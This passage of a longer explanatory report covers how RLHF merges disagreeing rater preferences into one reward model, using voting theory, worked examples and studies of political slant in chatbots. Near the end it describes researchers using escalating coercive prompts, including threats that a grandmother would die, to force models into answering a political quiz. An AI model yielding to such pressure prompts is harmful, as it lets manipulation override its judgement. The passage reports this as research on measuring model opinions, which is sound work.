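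People disagree far less about whether an assistant should be accurate, fluent and helpful. PRISM's participants rated the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little spread. They disagreed even about whether an assistant should reflect their own values, rating this 54 on average with a wide spread.

Preferences about tone differ very little between demographic groups. *HumT DumT* (2025) reports that people tend to prefer answers that sound slightly less human, and that in the PRISM data this preference did not vary significantly with race, gender or age. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, reports that demographics also do not consistently explain judgments in simple language tasks, such as deciding whether two words are similar, whether a sentence is positive, or whether one sentence follows from another.

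## How does training turn disagreeing ratings into one set of values?

When two groups of raters prefer different answers, the developer usually still trains one reward model on everyone's choices. That model has no input for who did the rating, so it can't score an answer differently for devout and secular raters. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, write that RLHF "largely sidesteps" the question of how to reconcile people's preferences. Training still reconciles them in some way, and the result depends on the formula used to fit the scores and on the size of the KL penalty.

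### Disagreement as noise

In the case of the parent whose sixteen-year-old no longer wants to attend church, answer A advises letting the girl decide, and answer B says that parents may fairly expect her to attend. If 60% of raters choose A, it may be that those raters would choose A every time and the other 40% would always choose B, or that every rater finds the question close and would choose A 60% of the time. If each person rates the pair once, the preference data look the same in both cases.

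The Bradley–Terry model describes the second case. It has one set of scores and attributes the 40% to random variation around them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this amounts to constructing a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everybody's choices. That user may not resemble any actual rater.

How much averaging the ratings matters depends on why the raters disagreed. If raters are there to extend the designers' judgment, as Coyne puts it, their disagreements are errors and averaging them out is sensible. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the disagreements in preference datasets into ten categories and found that most came from things like unclear tasks and the style of the response, so most disagreement is not about religion or politics. It still isn't simple noise, since someone who dislikes long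 answers will probably dislike the next one too. The standard reward models they tested failed to pick up these divisions.

### How a small majority becomes a near-certainty

If 60% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Reinforcement learning then multiplies the starting model's odds of giving A by exp(0.405/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Since the gap is the logarithm of the raters' odds, the result simplifies to

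odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (raters' odds for A)^(1/β)

The raters' odds of preferring A here are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the model gives A about 98% of the time.

Now suppose the raters were unrepresentative and only 45% of the public prefer A. Training on the public's preferences with β at 0.1 would have produced a model that gives A about 12% of the time. The 15-point difference between the raters and the public has become a gap of about 86 points in how often the assistant gives parents A. With β at 1, the gap would have stayed at 15 points.

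| Share of raters who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |

Modest differences between groups of raters could therefore have a large effect, but only if they change which answer the majority prefers. If 75% of the raters and 60% of the public preferred A, the sampling error would again be 15 points, yet with β at 0.1, training on either group's ratings would produce a model that gives A at least 98% of the time.

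The example also assumes that A and B are the only answers available. Suppose a third answer suggests asking the girl why she wants to stop, and in each group 80% prefer it to A and 80% prefer it to B. It would then beat both by the same margin whatever the mix of raters, and the sampling error would hardly matter.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that with no KL penalty, a 51% majority is enough for the model to give the majority's answer every time. With a penalty, the starting model's leaning also affects the result. The trained model reproduces the raters' split on every question only if the penalty's weight, β, is 1 and the starting model gives the answers equal probability, which real language models do not.

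If the starting model gives A only 1% of the time and β is 1, the 60% of raters who prefer A raise that share to about 1.5%. Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which minority opinions have almost no effect on the model's answers. The example shows that this can also happen to the majority's opinions. A perfectly accurate reward model would not prevent this, because the distortion comes from the starting model.

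The researchers tested whether this happens in practice by generating pairs of answers with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In many pairs, the starting model gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect answer length is part of the reason. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each successive piece of text, so long answers are usually far less probable than short ones.

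That makes the experiment weaker evidence about opinions. Two answers could both advise the parent to let the girl decide, yet one could be a thousand times less probable because it is longer. The experiment shows that models give some wordings much higher probability than others, but the probability of a single view may be spread over thousands of wordings, and the researchers did not add those probabilities up.

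*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that the pressure towards a single answer comes from maximising expected reward, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The formula above allows both explanations. A large β preserves the starting model's leaning, while a small β magnifies the raters' majority, and no single β makes the model match the raters on every question.

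Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that rewards the model for spreading its answers out. Their first version matched the reward model in theory but made OPT-1.3B produce mostly meaningless text, because meaningless answers vastly outnumber sensible ones and each got a small share of the probability. A second version, which applies the penalty only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model, reduced the mismatch by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT.

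### When the majority's favourite loses

With three or more answers, the reward model may not even rank the majority's favourite first. Suppose A still advises letting the girl decide, B now suggests that she come only on major holidays, and C says that she should come every week. Of the raters, 55% rank A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A. The table gives the share of raters who prefer each answer to each of the others:

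| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: let her decide | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B: holidays only | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C: every week | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A wins every head-to-head contest. But if raters compare each pair equally often, the fitted reward model ranks B first, about 0.53 points above A. Those scores imply that B would beat A 63% of the time, although only 45% of the raters prefer B to A. If the assistant starts with even odds between the two and β is 0.1, it would suggest B, the holidays, about 99.5% of the time.

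Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the general result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's income, religion or mood. When there is hidden context, the learned scores rank answers by their average win rate against the alternatives. This is a voting rule called the Borda count.

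*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the reward model ranks answers by their average win rates. Fitting the model adjusts each answer's score until its predicted average win rate equals the one observed in the raters' choices. In the example, B's scores predict wins of 63% against A and 82% against C, which average to the observed 72.5%. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the two orders must match. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give every answer any score.

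Siththaranjan and colleagues also found an effect of hidden context in real data. In Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but a reward model trained on the pooled data isn't told which standard a rater was applying. The researchers trained reward models on each set of ratings and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer above a safe one 3.7% of the time, and the one trained on helpfulness ratings did so 52.4% of the time. The model trained on both did so 25.1% of the time, about seven times as often as the one trained on harmlessness ratings alone. The raters were following different instructions rather than coming from different cultures, but the mathematics is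 the same.

It is debatable whether the Borda count is a bad way to merge opinions. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) find it counterintuitive that Borda picks red when three of five people choosing a colour rank blue first. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule favours broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower majority support. In the church example, everyone ranks the holiday compromise first or second, while 45% rank letting the girl decide last. Many people would call the compromise fairer. Critics usually say the rule rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

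*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts both "majority dissatisfaction" and "minority erasure" from this way of merging preferences. Both are possible, though they sound like opposites, because the result depends on how preferences are distributed and which answers raters compare.

### The answers that raters compare

In the church example, B comes first because it does so well against C, an answer that nobody ranks first. Without C, A would win with 55%. If raters compare answers drawn at random from a model's output, and c is the share of those answers that say what C does, then B's average win rate exceeds A's by

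0.45c − 0.05(1 − c)

This is positive only when c is above 10%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when a model wrote four answers to a prompt, only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. If the four answers were independent, about 4% of all answers were traditional. With C that rare, A would rank first. So a starting model that seldom produces conservative answers can change the winner, even when the right number of conservatives are rating and their preferences stay the same.

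Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that adding these near-duplicates can also change the scores of other answers. B would benefit, for example, if the model happened to write ten versions of C.

A developer can also reverse the outcome while preparing the data. If several raters judge each pair and the developer records only the majority's choice, answers are ranked by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. A wins two contests and B wins one, so A now comes first. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent projects take majority votes and treat the rest of the information as noise. Two companies with the same ratings would therefore produce different assistants, one permissive and one compromising, if they prepared the data differently.

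Raters who understood the Borda count could exploit it. If the 55% who favour A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 45% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A first with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport like this. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider the danger less pressing when there are very many possible answers and the result is a scoring rule rather than a single winner. A contractor who sees a small fraction of the comparisons would also struggle to work out which lie would help.

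### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. A minority of users badly need to hear about it.

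Suppose that mentioning the grant is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of users who are poor and −1 point to everyone else. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 points per user, so the chatbot should mention it. But 80% of users vote against mentioning it. With even starting odds and β = 1, the chatbot mentions the grant 20% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so about once in a million answers.

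Gölz and colleagues measure this sort of loss with a ratio they call distortion. They score each person's satisfaction with an answer from 0 to 1, then divide the highest average satisfaction any model could achieve by the trained model's average. A distortion of 2 means that average satisfaction is half of what was possible. A training method's distortion is the highest ratio it produces for any possible population of users.

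Their bounds depend on how consistently people choose. Each user picks answer x over answer y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−k × (u(x) − u(y))))

where u is the user's satisfaction and k measures consistency. (Gölz and colleagues write β for k, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

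when there are many possible answers. If people choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34.

The proof uses a population in which about 10% of users have a satisfaction of 1 with one special answer and 0 with every other. The remaining 90% have a satisfaction of 0 with the special answer and 0.05 with each of the others. The 10% choose the special answer almost every time and the 90% lean slightly against it, so it wins half of its comparisons, and every other answer also wins half. To the developer, the population appears to have no preferences, even though the special answer gives more than twice the average satisfaction of any other.

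RLHF does worse than this minimum. With no KL penalty and the same k, its distortion is above 2.34 but never more than about 5.5. When training has to stay close to the starting model, Gölz and colleagues construct cases where the distortion grows exponentially with k. Those cases require raters to compare a mix of answers very different from the starting model's. Developers often take the answers for comparison from the starting model itself, and the researchers leave open how large the distortion is in that situation. An alternative called Nash learning, which looks for a model whose answers do at least as well as any rival's in head-to-head comparisons, always achieves the minimum.

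These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that the users of a real assistant resemble them. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the differences between people are spread in the same way around every answer, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average satisfaction. That condition may roughly hold for differences caused by carelessness or passing moods. It's less likely to hold for religious differences, which affect how people rate an answer about church much more than one about spreadsheets.

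Comparisons also don't show which prompts matter more. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers two models that differ on only two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Even if everyone agrees on the better answer to each prompt, someone still has to decide which prompt matters more to choose between the models.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Giving strong feelings more weight would also give anyone who learned of it a reason to exaggerate. Halpern and colleagues describe less direct evidence of how strongly people feel, such as how long a rater takes to decide. One comparison from each person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views, but they report that two can under certain conditions.

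### Two conditions that reward models can break

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences, researchers evaluate voting rules using conditions called axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) applied two of them to reward models in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Under Pareto optimality, a reward model must rank one answer above another if every rater prefers it. Under pairwise majority consistency, when one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the reward model must produce that ranking if it can. In the church example, the majority's ranking is A, B, C, so a reward model that puts B first violates pairwise majority consistency.

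A reward model that could set each answer's score separately would meet at least the first condition, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also has the higher average win rate. Real reward models have to score answers that no rater has seen, so they calculate scores from an answer's features. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that the Bradley–Terry model and a broad family of similar methods can break both conditions with such scores.

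*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) outlines their counterexample. Two answers differ by a vanishingly small amount, and every voter prefers the same one. The feature weights that best fit the voters' larger disagreements over other answers happen to favour the answer nobody prefers, and the unanimous comparison has too little influence on the fit to correct the weights.

This proves that the failure is possible, not that it is common. Halpern and colleagues concede that unanimity is unlikely in practice and that developers often train the features along with the weights. But they also cite later work that extends the failure to more flexible reward models. The unanimity condition matters more for the dispute over values, since people who disagree about church are not unanimous.

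Ge and colleagues show that any linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair breaks Pareto optimality in some cases. They designed a more complicated rule that meets both conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical method that breaks them less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model.

### What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

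In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a group ranking. Arrow required that if everyone prefers A to B, the group does too. He also required that the group's ranking of A and B depend only on how individuals rank those two, and that a group that ranks A over B and B over C also rank A over C. With three or more options, only a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always decides, meets all of these requirements. Critics sometimes take the theorem to mean that no fair way of combining preferences exists.

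Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to RLHF and concludes that any rule with these properties must give all authority to a single rater. That is correct, but reward models don't have all of these properties, so it doesn't mean that ChatGPT or Claude follows one rater's wishes. A reward model that follows the Borda count breaks the second requirement. In the church example, the presence of C decides whether A or B comes first, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B.

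Majority voting breaks the third requirement instead. If a third of raters rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. No single set of scores can represent this cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. But this must depend on how varied the raters' preferences are. If raters differ only in how strict they think parents should be, and each prefers answers closer to their own position, majorities don't form cycles.

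Dai and Fleisig reject the "naive" conclusion that Arrow's theorem makes direct public input unworkable. They argue that which of the theorem's conditions matter depends on the decision. The theorem also covers only rankings, and Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that later theorists have studied rules that use strength of preference, approval or grades. An assistant also doesn't need one ranking for everyone, since it can give different people different answers.

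The theorem implies that a developer who merges rankings has to give up some attractive property. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) argue in *Differential Voting* that developers already make this choice through the loss function, the formula that measures how badly the scores fit the data. An engineer who uses the standard Bradley–Terry loss has chosen something close to the Borda count, probably without thinking of it as a political decision. An, Nakshbandi and Du also designed loss functions that correspond to other voting rules, including Copeland's.

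### How real training differs from the formulas

Dai and Fleisig list several ways RLHF differs from an election. Voters choose from a fixed list of candidates, while an assistant has endless possible answers, and each rater sees only a few of them. A 60–40 split over what to tell the parent may therefore never appear in the data. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons, for example, had only one contractor's judgment each, so they couldn't record a disagreement.

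*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* also cites a more favourable result. When a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF follows the majority on each pair and ranks first any answer that beats all the others. But if the only vote on a pair is one person's, the reward model would match its data, and the data could still be a poor guide to what the public wants.

Training on many prompts can help the reward model account for differences between raters. Its input doesn't identify the rater, but it does include the prompt, which can contain clues about the person who wrote it. A parent who mentions "our parish" probably has different expectations from one who writes "my ex's church". If raters write their own prompts, as they did for PRISM, the reward model could learn to favour different answers for the two parents. This wouldn't work where the developer supplies the prompts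 and assigns them to raters at random.

Raters also vote, in effect, on many prompts. Coyne mentions a common defence of majority rule, that people who lose on one issue have other chances to be in the majority. This defence is weaker for a group that is in the minority on most contested questions, as religious conservatives might be in a pool of young graduates. If 40% of raters are on the losing side of every such question, and the starting model gives both answers equally often, a model trained with β at 0.1 will give the minority's preferred answer about 2% of the time.

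Developers usually stop training before it reaches the solution the formulas describe. In the 60–40 example, a run might end when the assistant gives answer A 75% of the time instead of 98%. Xiao and colleagues say this appears to be one of OpenAI's methods, and that it reduces the distortion without removing it, because training still moves toward the same solution. Stopping early also preserves more of the starting model's leaning, which may be no closer to the public's.

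Finally, most developers combine several reward signals, so the raters' preference determines only part of the total reward. Suppose a developer adds a second reward for following its written rules, and this gives answer B half a point more than answer A. A's 0.405-point lead from the raters' preference becomes a deficit of about 0.095 points. With β at 0.1 and even starting odds, the share of answers that advise letting the girl decide drops from 98% to 28%, although 60% of the raters still prefer that advice.

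## Whose opinions do trained assistants express?

Nobody can predict what an assistant will say about abortion or guns from its developer's raters, rules and choice of β, so researchers test the finished models. They have given models opinion polls, asked ordinary people to judge the answers, and collected thousands of essays and poems written by models on political subjects. Most of these tests find a lean to the left, but they differ widely on its size, and only some of the results help show whether it matches the outlook of Bay Area technologists.

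### One poll question, sixty groups

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compiled OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls. One question is how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence. Respondents can choose "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" or "not at all", or refuse to answer.

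The researchers gave a model the question and the lettered options, then recorded the probability it assigned to each letter as the next piece of text. The model outputs these probabilities as logarithms, which in the paper's illustration are −0.6 for A, −0.8 for B and below −13 for C and D. Raising e to each power and rescaling the results to add to 1 gives about 55% for A, 45% for B and almost nothing for the other two. The researchers treated these percentages as the model's spread of opinion.

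Pew's respondents supply the spread to compare it with. Suppose 40% of Americans chose A, 20% B, 25% C and 15% D. The cheapest way to turn the model's spread into theirs is to move 25 points from B to C, one step away, and 15 points from A to D, three steps away. The distance is 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 3, or 0.70. The score for the question is

1 − distance / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options, leaving out refusal. Here the score is 1 − 0.70/3, or about 0.77, and a perfect match would score 1. Counting steps matters because, if every American answered "a great deal", a model that answered "a fair amount" would be closer to them than one that answered "not at all".

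A model's representativeness is its average score over all the questions. Santurkar and colleagues calculated this for the whole American public and for 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, widowed people and people aged 65 or over.

### What OpinionQA found in 2023

None of the nine models tested, from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, matched the American public's opinions well. All 60 demographic groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Training on human feedback didn't help, since text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned this way, matched the public less well than davinci, an older base model.

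Base models from both companies gave answers closest to those of people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, while OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberals and to high-income, well-educated people. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models, so human feedback did not automatically cause this shift. All nine models poorly matched the opinions of people aged 65 or over, widowed people, Mormons and those who often attend religious services.

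Part of the fall in representativeness came from a loss of variety in the answers, which is separate from a move to the left. On most questions text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option, and on one of them that option was approval of Joe Biden. A model with answers this concentrated scores badly whatever its politics. Suppose Americans split 55% to 45% on a yes-or-no question. A group that splits 65% to 35% scores 0.90, while a model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.55.

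To separate the two effects, Santurkar and colleagues also compared the models with sharpened versions of each group's views, which give most of the weight to the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 matched the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. So it leaned left, and it also left out the Democrats who disagree with most other Democrats. Training with a small KL penalty could make a model give an answer almost every time even if only a modest majority of raters preferred it, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

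The method makes the Biden result look stranger than it is because it counts only the lettered options. It therefore assigns an opinion of Biden even to a model that would tell a user it has none. A refusal option was available, but some tuned models gave it as little as 1% or 2% of the probability. In an ordinary chat, the same models might have declined to answer far more often.

### Newer models and the same questions

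OpenAI had retired most of these models by the time *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) gave 1,506 questions from 15 Pew polls to GPT-4.1. The model scored 0.709 against Democrats and 0.662 against Republicans. On a question with four options, these scores mean that it was about 0.87 steps from the Democrats and 1.01 steps from the Republicans. It was closer to the Democrats, but the difference was small compared with its distance from either party.

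Some researchers ask models to predict the public's opinions rather than give their own. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), many models put Kamala Harris's favourable rating during the 2024 campaign at 60% to 80% or more, when polls showed an almost even split. Their errors about Donald Trump were smaller, at 5% to 10%, and changed direction depending on the poll. The paper calls this a measure of what models "believe" about the country. A model that had learned from flattering coverage of Harris could overestimate her popularity without favouring her.

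### What Americans see in the answers

Few people ask ChatGPT to answer multiple-choice surveys, so Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford had people read the models' written answers. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions on topics such as transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. Americans then compared the answers in pairs and judged their slant (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgments.

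On 18 of the 30 questions, people judged nearly all of the models' answers left-leaning. They saw about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. Both Democrats and Republicans saw the second-most left-leaning slant in models from xAI, Musk's company. On average, people could not distinguish Google's models, or those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, from neutral.

The Democrats' judgments are the most persuasive evidence of a left-leaning slant. They saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies, though a milder one than Republicans saw. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in all eight companies' models, but partisans often think neutral coverage is biased against them, so their view alone would prove little. The same tendency would have led Democrats to see a slant to the right.

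One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", without mentioning victims' families or whether executions deter crime. People can agree on the facts and still disagree about this answer, because it depends on which values matter most. On other subjects, perceived slant is a worse guide. Hall told Harrison that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct, and that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh users' perceptions.

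When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant in the answers, rated them as better and trusted them more. One answer from a Google model, for example, gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty and described the states as still divided. If a sentence of instructions can change the answers this much, a model's default slant partly reflects the developer's choice not to change it. Hall also warned that a neutral stance can itself be slanted towards the status quo.

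### The *Washington Post*'s test in June 2026

The *Washington Post* updated the picture with *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them*. It put political questions to six models and sorted the answers by whether they made only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The results, as The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* relays them, were:

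| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab, Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

GPT-5.5 made an exclusively right-leaning argument only once. Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers, and Claude did so in 57%. These percentages are consistent with a list of 30 questions; if so, Claude and Grok differ by a single answer. DeepSeek placed near the top, but Americans had judged its earlier models close to neutral, so one test is a weak basis for ranking companies. Google's models ranked as the most balanced both times.

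Two of the results complicate Vance's argument that developers build their own worldview into their products. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya on Christian values and conservative principles, yet half of Arya's answers made only left-leaning arguments. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still leaned left overall. On transgender rights, though, Grok argued only the right-leaning side, which is also Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone at xAI intervened on that subject. The match suggests that an owner's views may shape a model's answers on particular questions without changing its overall lean.

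The test treats an answer that presents both sides as balanced, a standard that suits some questions better than others. Only Gemini offered an argument for using the American military to conquer new territory, saying it might strengthen the economy. A model that gave no argument for conquest counted as left-leaning. The Decoder objects that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. The 80% for GPT-5.5 is therefore a good measure of how seldom it offers the conservative case, but a poorer measure of how far its answers are from the average American's. GPT-5.5 did differ from most Americans on the death penalty, which it and DeepSeek both argued against. Gallup has found majority support for the death penalty for decades.

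### What the developers measure

By contrast, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias.

Its test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One version of an immigration question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. Another begins, "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's models, then graded each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults:

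- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- declining to answer without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Lower scores mean less bias, though even the ideal answers OpenAI wrote as examples scored above zero. Answers to neutral questions showed little bias. Charged prompts produced more, and strongly liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly conservative ones did. This asymmetry mildly supports what outside researchers found, and OpenAI had no incentive to find it.

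Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a model gives both political sides equally good help, using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and the other for one defending the Republicans'. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses.

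Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic also counted how often each model's answers acknowledged the opposing view. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Grok 4 in 34%, so most of their answers argued only the side the user had asked for.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement between Anthropic's results and the *Post*'s comes from the different requests they gave the models. A model that writes equally good essays for keeping and for abolishing the death penalty passes Anthropic's test. If the same model answers an open question about the death penalty with only the case for abolition, its answer is left-leaning by the *Post*'s standard. Anthropic's measure is more relevant to a conservative who wants help with a speech, and the *Post*'s is more relevant to an undecided voter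 who asks what to think.

OpenAI's figure of 0.01% is a share of all ChatGPT responses, and OpenAI says the rate is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare. If one response in a thousand concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses could still be 10% of the political ones.

The choice of grader also matters, and both companies used their own models. Anthropic checked its results with other graders and found that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Even so, two models that had learned from much the same text could still overlook the same slant, and Hall said in 2025 that AI could not yet accurately predict how users would perceive an answer.

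The graders also sometimes applied different standards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only said the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, the model with the lowest score.

Instructions may have helped Claude too. Anthropic ran its models with the standing instructions used on its website, including one to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. In the Stanford and Dartmouth experiment, a neutrality instruction reduced the slant that Americans saw, so GPT-5 might have done better with one, although Gemini came first without it. Anthropic acknowledges that the configurations differed and that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

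Tests with open questions are more relevant to the dispute over whose values an assistant encodes, because an assistant's own leaning can show most freely when the user hasn't said which side to argue.

### Opinions on a world scale

An assistant that leans towards the Democrats may still seem very American to people in Lagos or Jakarta. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA to compare a model's answers with those of people in different countries, using questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. By default, the model they tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When asked to answer as someone from another country, it gave answers closer to that country's, but sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring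 its answers closer to those of that language's speakers.

Tao and colleagues (2024) placed several of OpenAI's GPT models on the same two Inglehart–Welzel scales that Zhang and colleagues used. The models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They leaned consistently towards self-expression, but Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the models varied considerably between secular and traditional values. Telling a model which country to speak for improved the match for some countries and worsened it for others.

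These results support the complaint that assistants have the outlook of rich Western countries more than the complaint that they have San Francisco's, because self-expression values are also common in Sweden and New Zealand.

Models from outside the West differ from Western ones on some subjects. Buyl and colleagues, in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked models from several countries to describe well-known political figures, then assessed how favourable the descriptions were. Western and non-Western models differed in how favourably they described people involved in geopolitical conflicts, and the same model could describe a person more or less favourably in Chinese than in English. The method doesn't ask models for their opinions, and it covers a subject that tests of American politics leave out. A model's country of origin can therefore affect how it describes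 a Chinese dissident, even if it makes little difference to the model's answers about abortion.

Evidence from imitation tasks is similarly mixed. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 reproduced the views of American Democrats and liberals on abortion well, but did worse with Republicans and conservatives. Although it was built in China, the model was also poor at reproducing what low-income Chinese people and those without a college degree think about capitalism. People on low incomes made up 43.9% of the Chinese sample.

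Asking a model to represent another culture can also produce answers that match no country's culture. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) had models represent the cultures of different countries on six dimensions. The results for all the countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale, far from the results of surveys of real people. A user in Jakarta could find such an assistant foreign because it is bland, even if it isn't especially Californian.

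### Can a survey measure a model's opinions?

Some researchers doubt that these tests measure opinions at all. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on a left-right economic scale and a libertarian-authoritarian social scale. Each of its 62 statements has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the quiz to language models, 10 used prompts that pushed the model to pick an answer.

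When the researchers stopped pushing the models to choose an answer, all ten often failed to pick one. Three of the four GPT models never did. Of 100 such responses that the researchers read, 95% stressed the model's inability to hold an opinion and 63% gave arguments for both sides. To see what it took to get an answer, the researchers tried increasingly forceful prompts, including one warning that the researcher would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't answer. Some models complied and others refused. The prompts hardly changed GPT-4's behavior.

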